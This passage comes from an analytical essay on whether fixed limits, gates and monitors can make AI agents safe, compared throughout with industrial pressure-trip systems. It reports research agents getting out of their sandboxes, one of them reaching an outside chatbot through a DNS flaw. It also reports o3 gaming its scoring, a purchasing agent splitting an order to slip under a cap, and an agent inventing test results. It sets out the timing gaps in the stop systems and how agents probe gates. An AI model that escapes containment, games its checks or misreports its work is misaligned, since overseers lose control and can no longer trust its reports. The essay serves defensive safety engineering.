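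In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, and had postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had stronger safeguards.

The second failure came on 20 September. During training on a search task, an agent found a flaw in the settings of the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers.

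On 23 October, OpenAI said that its most advanced (frontier) models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It had also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A test like this is more useful than a review of the settings, because both earlier failures happened through routes that the existing controls had left open.

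OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the resulting arrangement. 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers around research models: a sandbox that restricts what a model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the cluster off from the internet. Monitoring software alerts security staff and stops the job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

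A central system called Control Room can also stop any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into their program. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the servers store the permission to run for a short time before checking it again. If the system fails, model output stops, much as a plant's shutdown valve closes when it loses power.

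The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In September most of the delay came after a person had started looking, so a faster stop would have made little difference without an earlier decision. The automatic stop removes the wait for a person to decide, but only for the event it is designed to stop, and only once the monitoring software detects that event. Even 35 seconds is long for a large job. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem. If each took one action per second, they would take 350,000 actions before the output stopped.

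The ban on internet access also ends when research does and OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work. The model can then also reach the company's internal messages and source code. At that stage OpenAI relies less on containment and more on tests of the model's behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring. It generally requires staff who use its coding agent to run a reviewer that sends risky operations back to them for a decision.

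## Which conditions for fixed limits hold for AI agents

OpenAI's network block and the vessel's high-pressure trip are both limits that people set in advance and a separate system enforces. The pressure trip works because pressure tracks the danger, engineers can calculate the margin, and closing the feed is safe. It also works because the controller cannot alter the trip, nothing in the vessel searches for a way around the valve, and the equipment fails at a fairly steady rate. Developers can meet most of these conditions for an agent that sends payments, but very few for an agent that gives advice.

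### Measuring the harm

A trip needs a measurement that rises with the danger. For some of an agent's actions, such a measurement is easier to get than a pressure reading. The price of an order, the number of files in a deletion, the speed requested from a motor and the address of a website all appear in the agent's request. A gate can read them exactly, with no drift or calibration error, before the action happens.

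A fixed limit does not catch wrong amounts that fall within it. For example, a $200 cap on refunds would not detect a wrong refund of $40. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in simulated airline customer service.

Advice has no equivalent number. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes guards that engineers can assure by conventional methods from guards that themselves need AI to perceive the world. A geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a fixed area, needs only a position reading, but a guard that keeps a car away from pedestrians has to recognise them. A filter for dangerous medical advice has the same difficulty and, like Ray's AI judges, must trade missed violations against false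 alarms.

Against this, Moon and Varshney (2026) argue in *Containment Verification* that the failures most worth preventing all cross a boundary that software can monitor. To steal data, make an irreversible payment, wipe a disk or tamper with monitoring, an agent has to send a request, which is a good reason to limit those actions first. But they accept that their method doesn't cover truthfulness or deception, and a person who follows an agent's bad advice can do a lot of damage without the agent requesting anything.

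### Calculating the margin

The vessel's analysts know that the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar per second and that the trip takes 5 seconds, so they set the trip point 1 bar below the safe limit. The same calculation works for an agent when the harm can be counted and there is a maximum rate at which the agent can cause it.

Suppose a company could recover from losing 5,000 customer records, but no more. An agent can delete 20 a second, and the monitoring software needs 60 seconds to stop it. The agent could delete another 1,200 records in that time, so the software has to start stopping it at 3,800 deletions. A gate that counts each deletion before it runs needs no margin, because it can block the 5,001st.

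This assumes the records are equally important, but one may matter more than the other 4,999. Counting deletions is easy, but predicting their effect on the business requires a model of the business. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research goal, and describes them as challenging to construct.

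Engineers who lack an accurate model of a system can often set limits by assuming the worst. A company can likewise assume that an AI agent will lose all the money it is allowed to spend and destroy every file it can reach. If the company can accept those losses, it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do. This method doesn't work well when the worst case is intolerable. An agent with full access to a company's email could send any document to anyone, so the only safe limit under that assumption is to remove the access.

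### Stopping halfway

Most of an agent's actions can be delayed. If a gate holds a payment for an hour, the money stays where it is. A halted language model does not keep giving off heat, as the fuel at Fukushima did after the reactors had shut down successfully.

Stopping an agent partway through a job with several steps can be unsafe. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database, and a limit stops it after 6,000. Those 6,000 are now only in the new database and the other 4,000 only in the old one, so neither database is usable by itself. Finishing the move or undoing it would be safe. An agent that runs something continuously, such as a building's cooling, also needs a fallback that takes over when the agent stops.

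In software, unlike in a plant, work can be undone. Programmers can group the 10,000 moves so that either all take effect or none do, or save a copy first. Ng and colleagues suggest that a harness could require a trial run on a saved copy to prove that a database change can be reversed within ten minutes. With such precautions, stopping an agent may well be safer than stopping a chemical reaction. They do not help once someone has read an email or a fraudster has withdrawn a payment, so a gate has to check emails and payments before the agent sends them.

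### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

A gate that runs outside the agent's sandbox is meant to be as independent as a plant's trip system, but in 2026 two of OpenAI's research models got past their containment through routes left open unintentionally.

Moon and Varshney try to replace testing with proof. They model the AI as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted types. A proof checker must then establish that the surrounding software produces only effects the policy allows, whichever action the procedure returns. The proof does not depend on any assumptions about the model, so it still holds if the model is cleverer or more hostile. They compare this to control rods that fall under gravity and relief valves that open regardless of what caused the pressure.

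The method was applied to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker. An information barrier kept the models from writing rules that the software would satisfy trivially.

In one respect this is stronger than anything on the vessel, because the proof covers every possible action, while a SIL 2 trip may fail once in a hundred demands. But the proof holds only if every effect passes through the checked interface, and Microsoft's agent broke that assumption when it rebuilt the GitHub login. Moon and Varshney recommend keeping a conventional sandbox underneath, and they point to Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain unauthorized privileges. The protection as a whole is therefore no better than the unproved layers below the proof.

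An agent can also influence a limit through the people who operate it. If the agent writes the summary that an approver reads, the approver is like a plant operator whose only pressure reading comes from the faulty controller. The approval gate should show the approver the exact action, taken from the request itself.

### Searching for gaps

People and AI agents look for another way when a limit blocks them, unlike gas stopped by a shutdown valve. The operators at Bayer worked around an interlock that held up their work, and the purchasing agent that could not place one order for $2,000 placed four for $500.

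Some agents exploit gaps even when told not to. Ng and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In these tests, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 percent of runs on a set of AI research tasks, including all 21 runs of one task.

Other cases need no search. Andrew Buchanan, a cybersecurity consultant at Lloyds Banking Group, asked an agent to survey a deliberately insecure website running on his home network. The agent surveyed the public copy on the internet instead, because nothing in its instructions ruled that out. Limiting the agent to a range of network addresses solved the problem.

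An agent can search for a harmful action that a gate will wrongly allow, which changes the reliability calculation. If a gate wrongly allows one harmful action in a hundred, at random, an agent that tries a new variation after each refusal has a 63 percent chance of getting one through within 100 attempts. At 1,000 actions an hour, that takes six minutes. If the gate instead locks the agent out after three refusals until a person has reviewed the case, the chance is about 3 percent. This is why a trip should not reset itself, and the reason is stronger for an agent than for a vessel.

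Ng and colleagues make the best case for fixed rules. They accept that agents can game these rules, but argue that the violations are visible and that developers can fix them within hours. A model may game a learned idea of good behaviour without anyone noticing. The purchasing log would show four orders, and a cumulative cap would close that gap permanently. However, a repair within hours is too late for an irreversible action, and someone still has to read the log and recognise the problem.

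### Failure rates that change with each update

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) is meaningful for a pressure transmitter because the same design fails in much the same way for years, but the ways AI agents fail are less stable.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. For each task they calculated:

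consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

*p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Many models also did worse when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

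The newest models broke rules much less often. Rabanser and colleagues still keep safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

The model may also change without warning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that companies often build on a model that another company maintains and updates. The vessel's owner would face a similar problem if the supplier replaced the transmitter overnight with a new design.

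On the other hand, evidence accumulates far faster for agents than for plants. A hundred demands on the vessel would take a thousand years, while a gate that receives five an hour will receive 3,000 in 25 days. If it handled them all correctly, that would support, with 95 percent confidence, a PFD below about one in 1,000.

That claim requires someone to confirm that all 3,000 decisions were right, and the result applies only while the model, the tasks and the users stay much the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble. Its record could become misleading if other drivers got used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

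A probability of failure on demand (PFD) also poorly describes a gate that follows a fixed rule, because such a gate fails systematically, not randomly. A PFD suits AI judges better, at least until an attacker finds wording that gets past them.

### Payments and persuasion

The table compares the vessel with two broad groups of agent actions.

| Condition | Pressure vessel | Payments, deletions, machine settings, network access | Advice, persuasion, research, long chains of harmless steps |
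|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shows in a measurable variable | Yes | Mostly, though a permitted action can be a mistake | Rarely |
| Someone can calculate the margin | Yes | Yes, for totals and rates | No |
| Stopping is safe | Yes | Usually, if the agent's work is reversible | Usually, but readers may already have acted |
| The limit is out of the controller's reach | Yes, if the systems are separate | Yes, if every action goes through the gate | Only for actions that use tools |
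| The controlled system does not search for gaps | Yes | No, but cumulative caps leave fewer gaps | No |
| Failure rates are stable | Roughly | Fixed rules fail through design errors, not at a steady rate | No |

Research tasks show why the right-hand column is so weak. Searching, reading, comparing and summarising are all harmless, and any mistake is in the conclusion. When Buchanan's agent could not complete some of its checks, it invented plausible results. No restriction on the network addresses it could reach would have prevented this. Buchanan had to require the agent to attach the raw output of its tools so that he could compare its findings with that output.

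Long chains of steps have a related problem. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a small early mistake can grow into a serious action later, while people check only occasionally. An agent might misread a supplier's price as per item instead of per box, rank the suppliers accordingly and order from the wrong one. The payment gate limits the loss if the chain ends in an order, but if it ends in a recommendation to the finance director, only the director can catch the mistake.

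So companies can make the actions in the right-hand column safer by controlling what follows from them. For example, an agent can research freely if a person or a gate checks the resulting payment. This does not work for persuasion, because persuasion affects the person who would do the checking.

### Eight reviewers or two and a half minutes

Speed is the strongest practical reason for fixed limits. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, an hour of the agent's work takes 8 hours and 20 minutes to review. Keeping up would require more than eight reviewers working without a break.

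If a rule checks every action and passes 0.5 percent of them to a person, that person reviews five actions an hour, which takes two and a half minutes. The time saved depends on how selective the rule is. The lenient AI judge in Ray's experiment blocked 12 percent of calls. At that rate, the company would need one full-time reviewer.

The reviewers' hours are only part of the cost. Say that one action in 5,000 is harmful, which is one every five hours, and that the rule picks out 90 percent of these. Only about one in 28 of the actions that reach the reviewer is then harmful, and the rest are false stops. If the reviewer also catches nine out of ten, the results for an agent that runs around the clock are:

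| Arrangement | Review time per hour of work | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | About five a day |
| People review everything | 8 hours 20 minutes | One every two days |
| A rule checks everything, a person reviews 0.5 percent | 2.5 minutes | About one a day |

The rule lets through about twice as many harmful actions as full review would, but takes half a percent of the labour. Full review probably looks better here than it would in practice, because people who see 4,999 harmless actions for each harmful one are unlikely to keep catching nine out of ten harmful ones. One harmful action a day may be tolerable if the worst is a wrong refund, but not if it is a deleted database, so the most damaging actions need a stricter rule or a ban.

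Waiting can take longer than reviewing. If the agent waits ten minutes for an answer at each of the five stops, an hour's work takes almost two hours. The company can let the agent work on other tasks while it waits, or have one person cover many agents. At two and a half minutes per agent, a reviewer could in theory cover 24 of them, but would then be judging a new action every 30 seconds with little idea of what each agent was trying to do.

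Nearly five false stops an hour will also make people want to loosen the rule. Offshore operators used their broadest bypass because it prevented nuisance trips, and an agent's owner can similarly raise a spending cap tenfold in a settings menu. As with an instrument that operators keep bypassing, the remedy is to find the rule that causes most of the false stops and make it more precise. Someone other than the agent's user should approve any wider limit, since the user benefits from fewer interruptions and may not bear the loss.

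### The dispute over bounding general agents

People disagree about whether anyone can define safe limits for an agent that may be asked to do almost anything, though few dispute that a company can cap an agent's spending.

Some researchers make the limits part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, describe a claim that the system is safe while it stays within a validated operating envelope, and that it will stop, do less or hand over to a person if it goes outside. This is more modest than claiming that the agent is safe, and people can check it while the agent runs. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation. Without monitoring, nobody can tell when the agent has left the envelope, just as a plant's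 trip system cannot tell that a setpoint has been crossed without a transmitter to measure the process.

Critics doubt that a general agent has a safe operating envelope to validate. Lee and colleagues themselves note that developers discover what a model can do after training it, so a hazard study may assess a less capable agent than the one in use. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) concludes that the general principles of nuclear defence in depth are useful for AI but many of its specific measures are not, partly because AI systems can fail in more varied ways.

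Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that general-purpose AI lacks definable hazards. A hazard study of a plant starts from its drawings, but no such drawings exist for an agent that plans a wedding and edits payroll software on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to aim for the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Even if the agent has no definable hazards, people can list those of the payroll office where it works, such as paying the wrong person.

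Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. They argue that testing alone cannot provide this assurance, citing ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months but whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

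The bridge example supports the value of theory, but engineers knew fairly well what a bridge was for and what loads it would carry. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of its advocates, responds to the main objections. A critic in the comments dismissed the idea that anyone could build a useful model of the world that reliably errs on the side of caution, or specify and verify any safety property that matters. The critic supported monitoring agents as they run, but thought monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

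That last point is wrong, because a proof holds only while its assumptions do, and people would need monitoring to find out that an assumption had failed. The critic's point about persuasion is stronger. A commenter on the same post asks how anyone could produce a cautious model of human psychology, and how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only for tasks with formally checkable answers. Advocates especially need to answer the second question, because a guarantee that covers only a small part of what companies want from agents will not stop them from deploying agents without one.

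Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the reliability study with Rabanser, take another approach from safety engineering. They want companies to measure how consistently an agent behaves, set minimum scores it must reach before it moves from a trial to real work, and report and investigate incidents. They do not try to prove what the agent will do. The minimum scores should be higher where nobody reviews the output. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but it should not act alone.

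Companies can follow this advice now, but the tests are too small to support the failure rates that plants require. Running 26 customer-service tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if the runs were independent and the agent broke no rules in any of them, its true violation rate could still be about 2 percent. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that companies might treat a good score as enough reason to deploy an agent.

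Research funding has moved towards the kind of limit that both sides accept. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, set out that year to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". In November 2025, the agency explained that it had dropped plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the team would have developed (ARIA, 2025). Its *Safeguarded AI* programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including software that contains AI agents. Easier proofs would strengthen limits on payments, files and networks, where people can already write down what they want to forbid. They would help much less with advice and persuasion, because nobody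 has yet written the rule to be proved.
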